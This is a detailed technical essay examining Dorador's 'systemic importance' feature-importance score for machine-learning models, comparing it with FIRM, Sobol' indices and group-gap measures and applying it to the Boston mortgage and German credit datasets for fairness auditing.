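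This inflation disappears when the scores are turned into shares only if it is the same for every feature. In a linear formula, it is the same for features with the same distribution, but not otherwise. With many applicants, the half-rank shift changes an evenly spread feature by 1.5 times as much, on average, as a random shuffle does. For a yes-or-no feature that splits the applicants in half, the factor is 2, because the shift changes every row and a random shuffle changes only half of them. For membership in a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the factor is only 1.11. The shift therefore lowers the score of membership in such a group by about a quarter relative to that of an evenly spread income.

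Yes-or-no features also contain many tied values, which the sorting routine must order somehow. If it uses the order of the rows, as many routines do, the method is deterministic only for a given row order, and rearranging the table can change which applicants receive the minority's code. The average change stays the same in a formula like the lender's, but it can differ in a forest, where the effect of changing a feature depends on the applicant's other features.

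Dorador also tests a faster version that skips the sorting and moves each value halfway down the table. If the rows are in random order, this is in effect one random shuffle.

### How far the other features move

When feature j changes, the propagation rule changes feature k by the change in j times the correlation between j and k. Because a correlation has no units, this product has the units of j, but the rule adds it to k, which may have different units.

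Suppose the lender records income in dollars instead of points worth 10,000 dollars each, and adjusts the formula so that every applicant gets the same score as before. Exchanging the race codes still changes race by 1, so the rule moves income by only 89 cents. Shifting income changes it by 20,000 dollars, so the rule moves home value, which is still measured from 1 to 4, by 12,000 points. Race's share drops almost to zero, even though the lender treats every applicant as before.

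An auditor who codes race as 0 and 1 gets a different answer about the same lender than one who codes it as 0 and 10. The usual remedy is to standardise every column first. In the four-row table, swapping the race codes is then a change of 2 standard deviations. Income moves by 0.89 × 2 = 1.79 standard deviations, or exactly 2 points, which is the difference between the two groups' average incomes. Home value moves by the same amount, so every score changes by 4 points and race's share rises from 21.8% to 38.5%.

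Dorador's definition does not include this step, and the published software does not show whether the author's own program performs it. A December 2025 copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists several importance methods but not the systemic score. According to PyPI's *trust-free* page, version 3.0.0 of the package added it. The package comes only as compiled files under a proprietary licence, so outsiders cannot read the code. They can still install the package and test it by multiplying one column by 1,000, refitting a linear model whose predictions stay the same, and checking whether the systemic scores change.

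Even on standardised data, the rule suits the stress-testing purpose only partly. A recession lowers most incomes and home values with them, whereas the half-rank shift raises half of the incomes and lowers the other half. A data error such as pasting the income column back in the wrong order does resemble a shuffle, but it leaves home values unchanged. The systemic score combines the shuffling of a data error with the spread of an economic shock, so it does not simulate either closely. Dorador presents it as a fast first approximation, makes no claim about cause and effect, and says it does not necessarily replace economists' more complex models of how shocks spread through a system.

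### Which correlations count

Two unrelated columns almost never have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite table, so without a cut-off, changing one feature would change every other feature at least slightly. Dorador therefore compares the real correlations with a quantile of the correlations among simulated features that are independent by construction. The user can choose the quantile, which is 0.9 by default.

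The cut-off depends on the number of rows, so the simulated table should have as many rows as the real one. At the default quantile, the cut-off is about 0.17 with 100 rows and 0.05 with 1,000. With four rows it is 0.8, because a third of all possible orders of two unrelated columns produce a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. At that cut-off, the correlation of 0.6 between income and home value would not count, but race's correlations of 0.89 would. Income and home value would each fall back to a change of 2 points, and race's share would rise from 21.8% to 30.9% although its raw score would not change.

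Dorador writes that the surviving correlations are probably real, with a confidence "intuitively (although not formally)" equal to the quantile. That confidence applies to a single pair of features, but a table with 12 features has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If all the features are independent, a tenth of the pairs, or about 6.6, will pass the default cut-off by chance. At a quantile of 0.99, which Dorador uses in the two lending studies, the expected number of false links is about 0.7.

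False links matter most for a protected attribute that the model does not use. Suppose the attribute is unrelated to the 11 other features, all of which the model uses. If the chance correlations are independent of each other, the attribute has a 69% chance of at least one false link at the default setting and a 10% chance at 0.99. One false link is enough to raise its score above zero. The effect is usually small, because with 1,000 rows a correlation just above the cut-off moves the other feature by only about a twentieth of the change in the attribute. A small positive score is therefore not proof of a proxy.

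The cut-off also depends partly on chance. To keep the results deterministic, Dorador fixes the random seed inside the program, and users cannot change it. If the simulation has 12 columns, like the table, only 66 simulated correlations determine the cut-off. The 0.99 quantile is then close to the largest of them, so another seed could give a noticeably different value.

### Direct and indirect parts

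Dorador splits each feature's systemic share into its direct share and an indirect part. Because the direct shares add up to 1 and the systemic shares do too, the indirect parts must add up to zero. If one feature has a positive indirect part, at least one other must have a negative one.

In the worked example, propagation raised the effect of income from 2 points to 3.2, but income's indirect part is −10.9 percentage points because the effect of race rose from 0 to 1.79, which reduced income's share of the total. A negative indirect part means that the feature's effect grew proportionally less than the total did. Dorador's definition accounts for this by describing amplification or dampening relative to the other features, but a reader could easily take a negative number to mean that correlation made the feature less influential.

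A negative correlation can also cancel part of a feature's effect. If income and home value had a correlation of −0.6, raising income by 2 points would lower home value by 1.2 points, and the lender's score would change by only 0.8. The indirect part does not show whether an effect was partly cancelled or the feature only lost share, so an auditor should also look at the raw scores.

Systemic shares also depend on which unused columns the table contains. With direct importance, an unused column adds nothing to the total, so it doesn't change the other features' shares. With systemic importance, it adds to the total whenever it correlates with a feature the model uses. If the lender's table had a second, identical race column, race's share would drop from 21.8% to 17.9%, and the copy would also have a 17.9% share.

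### What the simulations tested

Dorador simulated 192 scenarios with 50 repetitions each. The scenarios varied in the number of rows (100, 1,000 or 10,000), the number of features (10 or 100), the noise level (low or high), and whether the features were independent or mildly correlated. The outcomes were numeric or yes-or-no, and they depended on the features linearly or nonlinearly. Dorador derived the true importance scores from the fitted linear and logistic models. The table gives the average correlation between the estimated and true scores when both approaches use squared errors.

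| Setting | Half-rank shift | Shift by row order | One random shuffle | Ten random shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, linear outcome | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Regression, nonlinear outcome | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| Classification, linear outcome | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Classification, nonlinear outcome | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.863 | 0.879 |

The half-rank shift does best in every row, and the gap is widest in small or noisy tables. In linear regression it took about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 98 for ten random shuffles and 17 for a single shuffle.

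However, the comparison changes both the score and the way the values are rearranged. Dorador's methods measure how much the predictions change, while the random shuffles measure how much accuracy is lost, which brings in the noise in the outcomes. The shift by row order helps to separate the two effects. Because the simulated rows are in random order, this shift amounts to one random shuffle scored by changed predictions. In linear regression it reaches 0.941, against 0.900 for a random shuffle scored by lost accuracy. Sorting the values first adds another 0.012. About three quarters of the improvement therefore seems to come from leaving out the outcomes, and a quarter from the half-rank shift.

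The choice between absolute and squared changes matters more than the choice of shift. In linear regression, switching from squared to absolute changes raises the half-rank shift's correlation with the true scores from 0.953 to 0.996, and raises the row-order shift's correlation to 0.992. This would make sense if the true scores are proportional to the size of each weight in the formula, because squaring exaggerates the differences between large and small weights.

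Random shuffles produce less noise in large tables, so a fixed rearrangement has less to remove. Arun and colleagues prove, for a common measure of ranking accuracy, that the variance between random shuffles shrinks at least in proportion to the number of rows, provided the model scores each row separately. They also shuffled 381 groups of features ten times each in a Pinterest model. With 150,000 rows, a single shuffle ranked the features much like the average of the other nine, with a median rank correlation between 0.91 and 0.96 depending on the output and the accuracy measure. One shuffle of 150,000 rows also agreed better with a reference run on 1.5 million rows than ten shuffles of 15,000 did, using about the same amount of computation. They still recommend three to five shuffles for smaller samples, where Dorador's method also shows its largest gains.

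All 192 scenarios test only direct importance, so the high correlations in the table are not evidence that the propagation rule, the cut-off or the indirect parts are accurate. The only evidence for their accuracy comes from the two lending studies, where the true systemic importance of race or sex is unknown.

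## What the systemic score measures in a linear model, and where it misleads

A few lines of algebra show what the propagation rule measures in a linear model. The derivation below is not from Dorador's paper. It assumes that the auditor standardises every column, uses Pearson's correlation, applies no cut-off and measures squared changes.

### Covariance with the score

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, so f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . Suppose shuffling changes feature j by d in some row. The rule then moves every other feature k by rₖⱼ × d, where rₖⱼ is the correlation between k and j. The prediction changes by

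d × (w₁r₁ⱼ + w₂r₂ⱼ + …),

where feature j itself counts with a correlation of 1. For standardised columns, a correlation is the same as a covariance, the average product of two columns' distances from their averages. The sum in brackets is therefore the covariance between the model's score and feature j. It is the same in every row, and d² averages 2 under random shuffling, so

raw systemic score of feature j = 2 × Cov(f, xⱼ)².

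The direct score in the same model is 2wⱼ². Propagation thus replaces a feature's weight with the feature's covariance with the model's whole score. That covariance can be large even when the weight is zero.

In the loan example with many applicants, income and home value have a correlation of 0.8, so each has a covariance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 with the score. A's covariance with the score is the sum of its correlations with the two features, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

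| Feature | Covariance with the score | Raw systemic score | Systemic share | Direct share | Indirect part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.8 | 6.48 | 44.4% | 50% | −5.6 points |
| Home value | 1.8 | 6.48 | 44.4% | 50% | −5.6 points |
| A | 0.9 | 1.62 | 11.1% | 0% | +11.1 points |

The shares depend on the settings. If all three columns follow bell curves, measuring absolute changes instead of squared ones raises A's share to 20%, because the raw scores are then proportional to the covariance itself. Spearman's correlation lowers A's share slightly, to 10.5%. The half-rank shift multiplies every raw score by the same factor of about 1.3, so it doesn't change the shares.

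### The group gap

A protected attribute often has only two values. If a fraction p of applicants belong to one group and the rest to the other, the covariance between the score and the standardised attribute is the group gap times the square root of p(1 − p). The raw systemic score is then

2p(1 − p) × (group gap)².

This is because random shuffling gives a fraction 2p(1 − p) of applicants the other group's label, and the rule moves each of their scores by exactly the difference between the two group averages. In the loan example, with two equally large groups, the gap is 1.8 points and the raw score is 2 × ¼ × 1.8² = 1.62. The four applicants' scores likewise all changed by the group gap of 4 points once the columns were standardised.

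The link between covariance and the group gap was known before the systemic score. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) use it to show that any group gap in a linear model appears as a correlation between the model's output and the attribute. In *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this result for yes-or-no decisions.

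For a linear model and a two-group attribute, the raw systemic score therefore depends only on the group gap and the group sizes. An auditor can find the gap by comparing the model's average output in each group, without shuffling any data.

The systemic score also depends on the group sizes, which makes it harder to interpret than the gap. If the gap stays at 1.8 points while the smaller group shrinks from half of the applicants to a tenth, A's raw score falls from 1.62 to 0.58 and its share from 11.1% to 4.3%. If the group is one applicant in a hundred, the share is 0.5%. The lender treats members of the group just as badly in all three cases, but the score averages over everyone, and few labels change when a group is small. A low systemic share is therefore weak evidence that the model treats a small minority like everyone else.

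### Disturbed rows that look like real ones

Propagation has an advantage over shuffling one column. Each applicant's home value is 0.8 times income plus a remainder that income does not predict. When the auditor replaces an applicant's income, propagation updates the part of home value that income predicts and keeps the remainder.

If the features are *jointly Gaussian*, meaning that every weighted sum of columns follows a bell curve, this remainder is independent of income. The new income is a real applicant's income, and the remainder is independent of it too, so the disturbed rows have the same joint distribution as the original table. The argument works for any number of features and for the half-rank shift, which also leaves the distribution of incomes unchanged.

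For the lender who adds a bonus when income and home value are far apart, plain shuffling triggered the bonus far too often and more than tripled income's score. With propagation, the bonus remains as rare as among real applicants, and income's raw score rises only from 6.48 to 6.6 at most. Hooker and Mentch's objection to impossible rows is therefore weak when the data are close to Gaussian, but it still applies when they are not, as with yes-or-no features.

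### Why a negative indirect part can mislead

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the indirect parts sum to zero for any model and any data. A feature therefore loses share whenever the total grows by a larger factor than its own raw score. In the loan example, propagation multiplies income's raw score by 3.24, from 2 to 6.48, and the total by 3.65, from 4 to 14.58. Income's indirect part is negative even though correlation more than tripled its raw score. If the auditor deletes column A from the table, the indirect parts of income and home value both become zero, although the formula and the correlation between the two features have not changed.

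In one of the lending studies, Dorador interprets a negative indirect part as a sign of "decoupling", meaning that the feature is less connected to the others than average. The loan example shows that this interpretation doesn't always hold. Income has the strongest connections of the three features, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, yet its indirect part is negative. Feature A has the weakest connections, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.4, but the only positive indirect part.

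For a feature the model uses, dividing the raw systemic score by the raw direct score is a better way to tell whether correlation amplifies the feature's effect (a ratio above 1) or dampens it (a ratio below 1). An unused feature has a direct score of zero, so its ratio is undefined, but its raw systemic score can be interpreted on its own.

### The Feature Importance Ranking Measure

Sixteen years before Dorador's score, *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) defined one that measures nearly the same thing, called FIRM. It starts from the average prediction among all cases that share a value of a feature, such as all applicants with an income of 2. The FIRM score for income is the standard deviation of this average across the population, so it is zero if the average is the same at every income.

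For a linear model with jointly Gaussian features, FIRM equals the covariance between the score and the feature, divided by the feature's standard deviation. FIRM is 1.8 for both income and home value and 0.9 for A, so the raw systemic score is twice the square of FIRM. For a two-valued feature, FIRM is the group gap times the square root of p(1 − p) in any model. FIRM and the systemic score rank the features of a linear model identically under these conditions.

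Zien and colleagues wanted a score for features that the model does not use. To test their score, FIRM, they generated random DNA sequences and planted the string GATTACA in half of them, near position 35. They replaced one letter of each planted copy with a randomly chosen letter, which introduced an error in about three quarters of the copies. They then trained a classifier on 5,000 sequences. Its weights for the full string were erratic, because the intact string was rare and shorter pieces of it were more reliable predictors. FIRM still ranked GATTACA as the most important string, since sequences that contain it also contain all the shorter pieces. The test used a single artificial dataset with a known distribution of letters, but it shows why a biologist would want to score a feature through other features correlated with it.

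Zien and colleagues consider two almost perfectly correlated features and a training method that arbitrarily picks one and gives the other a weight of zero. FIRM gives both features nearly the same importance, and Zien and colleagues present this as an advantage because it corrects for the arbitrary choice. It may be a drawback for an auditor, because neither FIRM nor the systemic score shows which of the two features a lender's model uses, so the auditor still needs the direct score.

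On the training data, the errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with every feature it was trained on. Each of those features' covariance with the model's output therefore equals its covariance with the outcome, whatever other features the model uses. Suppose repayment is income plus home value plus noise. A lender who trains a formula on income alone gets f = 1.8x₁. Income's raw systemic score is 6.48, the same as in the formula with both features, while its direct score rises from 2 to 6.48.

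An auditor could therefore calculate the raw systemic scores of the features in a least-squares model from the training data, without querying the model. Zien and colleagues likewise write that using the training labels in place of a model's scores will usually give similar results. An auditor learns more about the particular model from the systemic score of an attribute left out of training, because that attribute's covariance with the model's score depends on how the lender used the other columns.

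*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) proposes a "trigger index" with the opposite aim of separating features that enter the response directly from features that only correlate with those. In one simulation, two features entered the response directly, and a third, the proxy, was 0.7 times the first plus noise. The index clearly separated the two direct features from the proxy at every level of correlation tested, while TreeSHAP, a common explanation method for tree-based models, gave the proxy a positive score. The index is useful to a scientist who wants to discard redundant columns, but an auditor using it to look for proxies of race would miss them.

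### The same idea in sensitivity analysis

Engineers who study computer simulations had also dealt with inputs that act through other inputs. They typically use *Sobol' indices*, which measure how much of the variance in a model's output comes from each input. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) reviews earlier work that, for linear models, split each input's share of the variance into a part due to its own variation and a part due to its correlation with other inputs. This split identifies inputs that matter only through correlation.

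Mara and Tarantola extended this in 2012 to four indices per input, which Bénesse and colleagues apply to fairness. A *full* index includes the effects of the input's correlation with other inputs, while an *independent* index covers only the part of the input that the others do not predict. Each has a *first-order* version, which measures the input's effect on its own, and a *total* version, which adds its joint effects with other inputs. The full first-order index is FIRM squared, divided by the variance of the model's output. In the loan example, where that variance is 3.6, this index is 0.9 for both income and home value and 0.225 for A, whose independent indices are both zero.

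Bénesse and colleagues call an effect like A's a "bouncing" effect, since the attribute affects the output only through another input. They tested the indices on a formula that doubled a feature X and did not use a sensitive attribute S, which had a correlation of 0.5 with X. In theory, the two full indices for S should be 0.25 and the two independent indices should be 0. The estimates were 0.24 or 0.25 for the full indices and 0 for the independent ones.

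For jointly Gaussian features and random shuffling, the raw systemic score equals the full total index times twice the variance of the output, even if the model is not linear. This is because the propagation rule replaces one feature and keeps the part of each other feature that it does not predict, which is how the full total index is defined. In this setting, Dorador's rule is a quick way to calculate a quantity that sensitivity analysts already had.

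The total index also picks up joint effects that FIRM misses. If a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, the average prediction is zero at every value of either feature. FIRM therefore scores both features zero, but each has a full total index of 1 and a positive systemic score.

Sobol' indices also avoid the problem with negative indirect parts, because they divide by the variance of the model's output instead of the sum of all the scores. If the auditor adds an identical copy of A to the table, A's systemic share drops from 11.1% to 10%, but its Sobol' index remains 0.225. However, the indices do not add up to 1. For users who need shares that do, Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects, which divide the variance using a method from game theory. These are 45.9% for income, 46.4% for home value and 7.7% for A.

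### When effects cancel

Suppose a lender subtracts existing debt from income, so f = x₁ − x₂. Income and debt are independent, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with A. The covariance between f and A is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and A's systemic score is also 0, although both features are proxies for A.

Whether this zero is a mistake depends on what the auditor is asking. The group gap is also zero, and if the features and A are jointly Gaussian, the lender's scores are independent of A. Neither standardising nor conditional sampling can change the result, because the scores contain no information about A. An auditor who wants to know whether the formula contains proxies has to examine its individual terms.

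Yeom and colleagues do this by examining *components* of a linear model, which are versions of the model with each weight multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. A component counts as a proxy if its squared correlation with the protected attribute and its variance as a fraction of the model's variance both reach set thresholds. In the debt example, income alone has a squared correlation of 0.25 with A, and its variance is half the model's. It is therefore a proxy at any thresholds up to those values, and debt is another. The search requires the model's weights, so it does not work on a black box.

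Cancellation can also hide an attribute that the lender uses directly. Suppose the score is income minus 0.5 × A, which removes the part of income that A predicts. The covariance with A is again 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If income and A are the only columns, A has a direct share of 20% and a systemic share of zero, so an auditor who reports only the systemic score would miss that the lender uses A to adjust every applicant's score.

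Statisticians call a feature with a similar role a *suppressor*. It carries no information about the outcome, but the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores for a two-feature model of this kind in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Permutation importance gives the suppressor a positive score, while FIRM gives it exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues regard the zero as correct because their definition requires an important feature to be associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) likewise points out that when a model uses a feature related to an attribute, it may do so only to remove the attribute's influence from other features. Both zeros are reasonable for a scientist who wants to learn about the outcome. For an auditor, the remedy is to report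 the direct score next to the systemic one.

### Groups that differ in spread

Two groups may have the same average score but face different decisions. Suppose scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 in both groups and a standard deviation of 2 in group A and 1 in group B. A lender who accepts everyone above 2 accepts 15.9% of group A and 2.3% of group B. If the groups' features also differ only in spread, group membership has no correlation with any of them, so the propagation rule leaves them unchanged and the systemic score is zero.

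The systemic score is still zero if the auditor analyses the lender's yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores. The groups' decisions differ by 13.6 percentage points, which FIRM detects because it averages the decisions of real applicants in each group. A decision with a cut-off is not a linear function of the features, so the link between the systemic score and the group gap no longer holds. Standardising does not help, because a correlation of zero stays at zero.

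Conditional sampling helps if it keeps each applicant's position within the group. For example, an applicant one standard deviation above the average of group B, with a score of 1, would move to one standard deviation above the average of group A, with a score of 2. With groups of equal size, shuffling the labels this way changes the scores by a mean square of 0.5, which corresponds to a full total index of 0.1. Taking the new score from a random member of the other group would not work, because the scores would change a lot even if they were unrelated to group membership.

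Another option is to compare whole distributions, as Bénesse and colleagues do with Cramér–von Mises indices. These compare the groups' shares of scores below every possible cut-off and average the squared differences. In this example the index is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is positive but easy to overlook. Bénesse and colleagues also apply the indices to a classifier that predicts whether people in the Adult dataset, a standard set of 48,842 records, earn more than $50,000 a year. They find that sex plays an important role through other features, and say this is why deleting the sex column does not make the classifier fair.

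*Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms* (Vidovic, Müller and colleagues, 2016) extends FIRM in a similar direction by linking it to a general measure of statistical dependence, which can also detect relationships that leave the average unchanged. The calculation becomes slow with large samples, and the paper's tests use DNA and images of digits, not decisions about people.

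### Yes-or-no features pushed to fractions

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 70% of group A and 30% of group B own their homes. The correlation between group and ownership is then 0.4. When the half-rank shift gives every applicant the other group's label, the rule lowers ownership by 0.4 in group A and raises it by 0.4 in group B. If owners are coded as 1 and non-owners as 0, owners in group A move to 0.6 and non-owners to −0.4, while owners in group B move to 1.4 and non-owners to 0.4.

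A linear formula gives sensible results even for these impossible values. If ownership is worth one point, every applicant's score changes by 0.4, which is the group gap. A decision tree that splits on whether ownership is above 0.5 leaves every applicant's prediction unchanged, so the systemic score is zero despite the gap.

If the ownership rates are instead 80% and 20%, the correlation is 0.6, so owners in group A drop to 0.4 and non-owners in group B rise to 0.6. The tree then gives a different answer for 80% of applicants, although the group gap is only 0.6 points. A modest increase in correlation has raised the average change from zero to more than the gap.

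Dorador applies the method to tables with many yes-or-no columns. Fractions in these columns do no harm in one of the two lending studies, which uses linear formulas. The other uses logistic regression, whose curved output can distort the changes somewhat but does not jump as a tree's does. Standardising does not solve the problem, because the columns still contain fractions after they are converted back to the original units.

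Conditional sampling solves this problem by assigning each disturbed row either yes or no, at the rate found among similar applicants. But it requires a model of how every feature depends on the others. The usual method, the *Rosenblatt transform*, converts correlated features one after another into independent ones. Iooss and Prieur note that the result depends on the order of the features, and the standard version requires continuous features. For a protected attribute with two groups, an auditor can avoid modeling these dependencies by averaging the model's predictions for the real members of each group, which is all FIRM requires.

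### Features in different units

The rule gives different answers in different units because it uses a correlation to predict how far home value moves. That prediction needs the slope of a regression line, which is the correlation times the ratio of the two columns' standard deviations. The slope and the correlation are equal only if the columns have the same standard deviation.

In the loan example, if the auditor standardises only income and home value, a two-group attribute A has a systemic share of 3.0% when coded as 0 and 1, and 76% when coded as 0 and 10. If the auditor uses slopes instead of correlations, A's share is 11.1% under either coding.

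Zien and colleagues had made a similar objection to using a model's raw weights as importance scores, because rescaling a feature's column changes its weight without changing the predictions. Their formula for Gaussian features divides the covariance by the variance of the disturbed feature, which gives the slope. With this slope, the raw systemic score becomes 2 × Cov(f, xⱼ)² / Var(xⱼ), and the features' units cancel.

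Standardising every column has the same effect if the auditor also uses Pearson's correlation. Spearman's correlation is not a regression slope, even on standardised columns. In the four-row table with one extreme income, a rule based on Spearman's would move home value about twice as far as the regression line would. An auditor could keep Spearman's correlation to decide which features are linked and use a regression slope to decide how far to move them.

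### Correlation without a causal direction

Correlation is symmetric, so the rule treats a change in income as moving home value as much as a change in home value moves income. Causal effects are rarely symmetric. Suppose higher incomes lead people to buy more expensive homes, but a rise in house prices doesn't affect incomes. The systemic score is 6.48 for both features. This matches the effect of an actual change in income, which would alter the lender's score through both features, with a mean squared change of 6.48. But a change in home value would alter the lender's score only through home value, with a mean squared change of 2.

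Dorador makes no causal claims for the score, which limits its use for stress tests. A bank that wants to know how falling house prices would change its lending decisions needs the 2, not the 6.48. Neither standardising nor conditional sampling fixes this, since both only describe which values occur together.

Correlations can also break down. Zhu and Apley discuss a formula that adds two features with equal weights and a strong negative correlation. If the correlation is −0.9, each feature has a covariance of only 0.1 with the formula's output, so its raw systemic score is 0.02, compared with a direct score of 2. Each feature appears harmless as long as the other offsets it, but if someone controls the two separately, the output responds to each at full strength. Zhu and Apley use the example to criticize scores that divide up the variance of the output, but it matters at least as much for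 stress tests, because a crisis may break the usual correlations.

The fix is to state assumptions about causes explicitly, usually in a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Bénesse and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where gender may influence which department applicants choose, and some departments are more competitive. Gender can therefore affect admission without a direct arrow between the two. Bénesse and colleagues show that an independent total index of zero rules out a direct arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision, while a full total index of zero rules out every path.

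These conclusions assume that nothing else in the diagram causes the sensitive attribute. That is plausible for sex or age, but selection can still affect the data. If a bank advertises to wealthy members of one group and to everyone in the other, group and income will be correlated among its applicants even if they are unrelated in the population. The systemic score will then attribute the income difference to group, and an analyst can trace the difference to the advertising only by knowing how the bank found its applicants.

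## Systemic importance applied to two lending datasets

Dorador applied systemic importance to two public datasets of loan applications, one from Boston and one from southern Germany. For each dataset, Dorador scored a model that uses every feature, then a *sparse* model (one that gives some features a weight of zero) without access to the protected attribute. The scores in the tables below come from the paper's first version, posted on 15 December 2025.

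### The Boston mortgage applications

US lenders report their mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The reports for 1990 showed that lenders turned down black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders replied that the reports left out credit histories and other facts that might explain the difference. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked 131 local lenders for 38 more pieces of information on nearly every black or Hispanic applicant from that year and on 3,300 white applicants.

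Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, found that this information explained much, but not all, of the difference. They estimated that lenders would still have denied 17% of minority applicants with the same finances, jobs and neighbourhoods as white applicants, compared with 11% of white applicants. The study drew criticism, which the bank answered three years later in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*.

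Dorador uses an extract that is common in econometrics, with 2,041 white and 339 black applicants. The applications are from 1990, although R Documentation's *Mortgage applications in Boston* dates the extract to 1998–1999 and R Documentation's *The Boston HMDA Data Set* dates it to 1997–1998. Dorador's models predict one of its 13 columns, the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of an applicant's income that goes to debt payments. The other 12 are housing costs as a share of income, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, two credit scores, the unemployment rate in the applicant's industry, and seven yes-or-no columns. These seven record race, a bad public credit record, refusal of mortgage insurance, self-employment, being single, buying a condominium, and whether the lender denied the loan.

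An ordinary linear regression on all 12 features explained about 49% of the variance in the ratio among applicants held out of training. The sparse model, which came from Dorador's TRUST algorithm restricted to a single linear formula, explained 48%. When it had access to all 12 features, it kept 10.4 on average. For the audit, Dorador refitted it without race.

| Model | Measure of change | Systemic share of race | Direct | Indirect |
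|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Squared | 1.46% | 0.03% | 1.43 points |
| Ordinary regression | Absolute | 4.80% | 0.92% | 3.88 points |
| Sparse model without race | Squared | 1.11% | 0% | 1.11 points |
| Sparse model without race | Absolute | 4.19% | 0% | 4.19 points |

Dorador concludes that the sparse model still relies on race through correlated features, such as the loan-to-value ratio, the consumer credit score and the denial column, and puts this reliance at between 1% and 4% of the model's total. The two figures are for the same model and data, and differ only because one averages squared changes and the other absolute changes. Both are well below the 8.3% that each of the 12 features would have if all had equal shares.

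### Forty times or five times

Dorador points out that race's systemic importance in the ordinary regression is more than 40 times its direct importance. With absolute changes, the multiple falls to about 5.

Squaring accounts for most of this drop. In a linear model, propagation multiplies the change in every applicant's prediction by the same number. If shuffling race alone moves a prediction by 1 unit and propagation raises this to 5, the ratio is 5 for absolute changes and 25 for squared ones. Here the ratio of the absolute shares is 4.80/0.92, or 5.2, and its square is 27. The ratio of the squared shares is 1.46/0.03, or about 49. The rest of the difference comes from converting the raw scores to shares, because propagation increases the two totals by different factors.

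The multiple of 49 is also imprecise. A direct share that rounds to 0.03% could be anything from 0.025% to 0.035%, so the true multiple is between about 42 and 59. It is this large mostly because the direct share is close to zero, so an auditor would learn more from the raw scores, which the paper does not report.

### A prediction that decides nothing

When deciding on a mortgage, lenders use the applicant's actual debt-to-income ratio, calculated from payments and income, rather than a predicted one. Munnell and colleagues found that an increase of 11 percentage points in the ratio raised the probability of denial by about a third. Dorador's model, which predicts the ratio, is a reasonable test case for an importance score, but if its predictions depend on race, that is not evidence that a lender treated anyone unfairly. Dorador nevertheless describes the result as a potential regulatory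 compliance problem.

The denial column makes the result harder to interpret. Lenders make their decision after the ratio is known, so the model estimates an earlier value from a later event, and no lender could use the model on a new application. The Boston researchers also found a racial difference in denials that the applicants' finances did not explain. If lenders in 1990 did treat black applicants more harshly, the denial column reflects that treatment, and race's systemic score partly measures it.

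A rough calculation suggests that this matters. Among both white and minority applicants, the median debt-to-income ratio was 4 points higher for denied applicants than for approved ones. Lenders denied 28% of the black applicants in the extract and 9% of the white ones. A model using only the denial column would therefore predict a ratio about 0.8 points higher for black applicants on average (19% of 4 points). The simplest check would be to remove the column, refit both models and recompute the importance of race.

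It is also unclear whether Dorador standardised the columns, which would change how much each proxy contributes. The correlation between race and denial is about 0.20, so exchanging the race codes without standardising would move the denial column by 0.20, close to the real difference of 0.19 between the groups. The consumer credit score has a similar correlation with race, about 0.22, but the groups really differ by 1.05 points on a six-point scale. Without standardising, the rule would move the credit score by only about a fifth of that difference.

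### What the group gap shows in the same data

*The Sorted Effects Method* (Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo, 2015) lists averages by race for most of the columns in the same 2,380 applications. The average debt-to-income ratio is 35% for black applicants and 33% for white applicants. An ordinary regression predicting this ratio with race as a feature reproduces each group's average exactly on its training data, so its average predictions for the two groups also differ by about 2 percentage points. This gap has a unit and shows which group has the higher predictions, unlike a systemic share of 1.46% or 4.80%.

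In the Boston researchers' larger sample, the ratio had a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 339 black and 2,041 white applicants, that gives the gap a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so the gap is probably real but could be less than 1 point. Race accounts for roughly 0.8% of the variance in the regression's predictions, or between 0.2% and 1.8% allowing for the rounding of the two averages. This supports Dorador's finding that the dependence on race is small.

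The gap in denials is much larger, at 19 percentage points. Chernozhukov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the lenders' decisions and calculated how much each applicant's predicted probability of denial would change if only race changed. The change averaged 5.3 percentage points and ranged from about 0 to 15 points across applicants. Roughly 14 of the 19 points are therefore associated with differences in the other columns, such as credit history. The split is approximate because the model is not linear, but it separates direct from indirect dependence much as Dorador's score does, and for a decision that affected the applicants.

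*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) reports gaps of this kind for mortgage applications in New York State in 2022. The denial rate was 17.0% for 6,744 black applicants and 9.5% for 82,721 white applicants, and their average debt-to-income ratios were 39.1% and 36.2%, respectively. Differences this large would arise by chance alone in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The paper then examines which paths lead from race to denial, which neither a group gap nor a systemic score can identify alone.

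### The German credit data

The second dataset contains 1,000 loans with 20 features, 7 numerical and 13 categorical. The models predict whether a borrower is a high credit risk, and 30% of the borrowers are. This target is much closer to a lending decision than the one in the Boston study. The protected attribute is a single column that combines sex and marital status.

Dorador fitted an ordinary logistic regression with all 20 features and a sparse one with a strong penalty on its weights. The ordinary model ranked a randomly chosen high-risk borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen low-risk one 79% of the time, and the sparse model 73% of the time.

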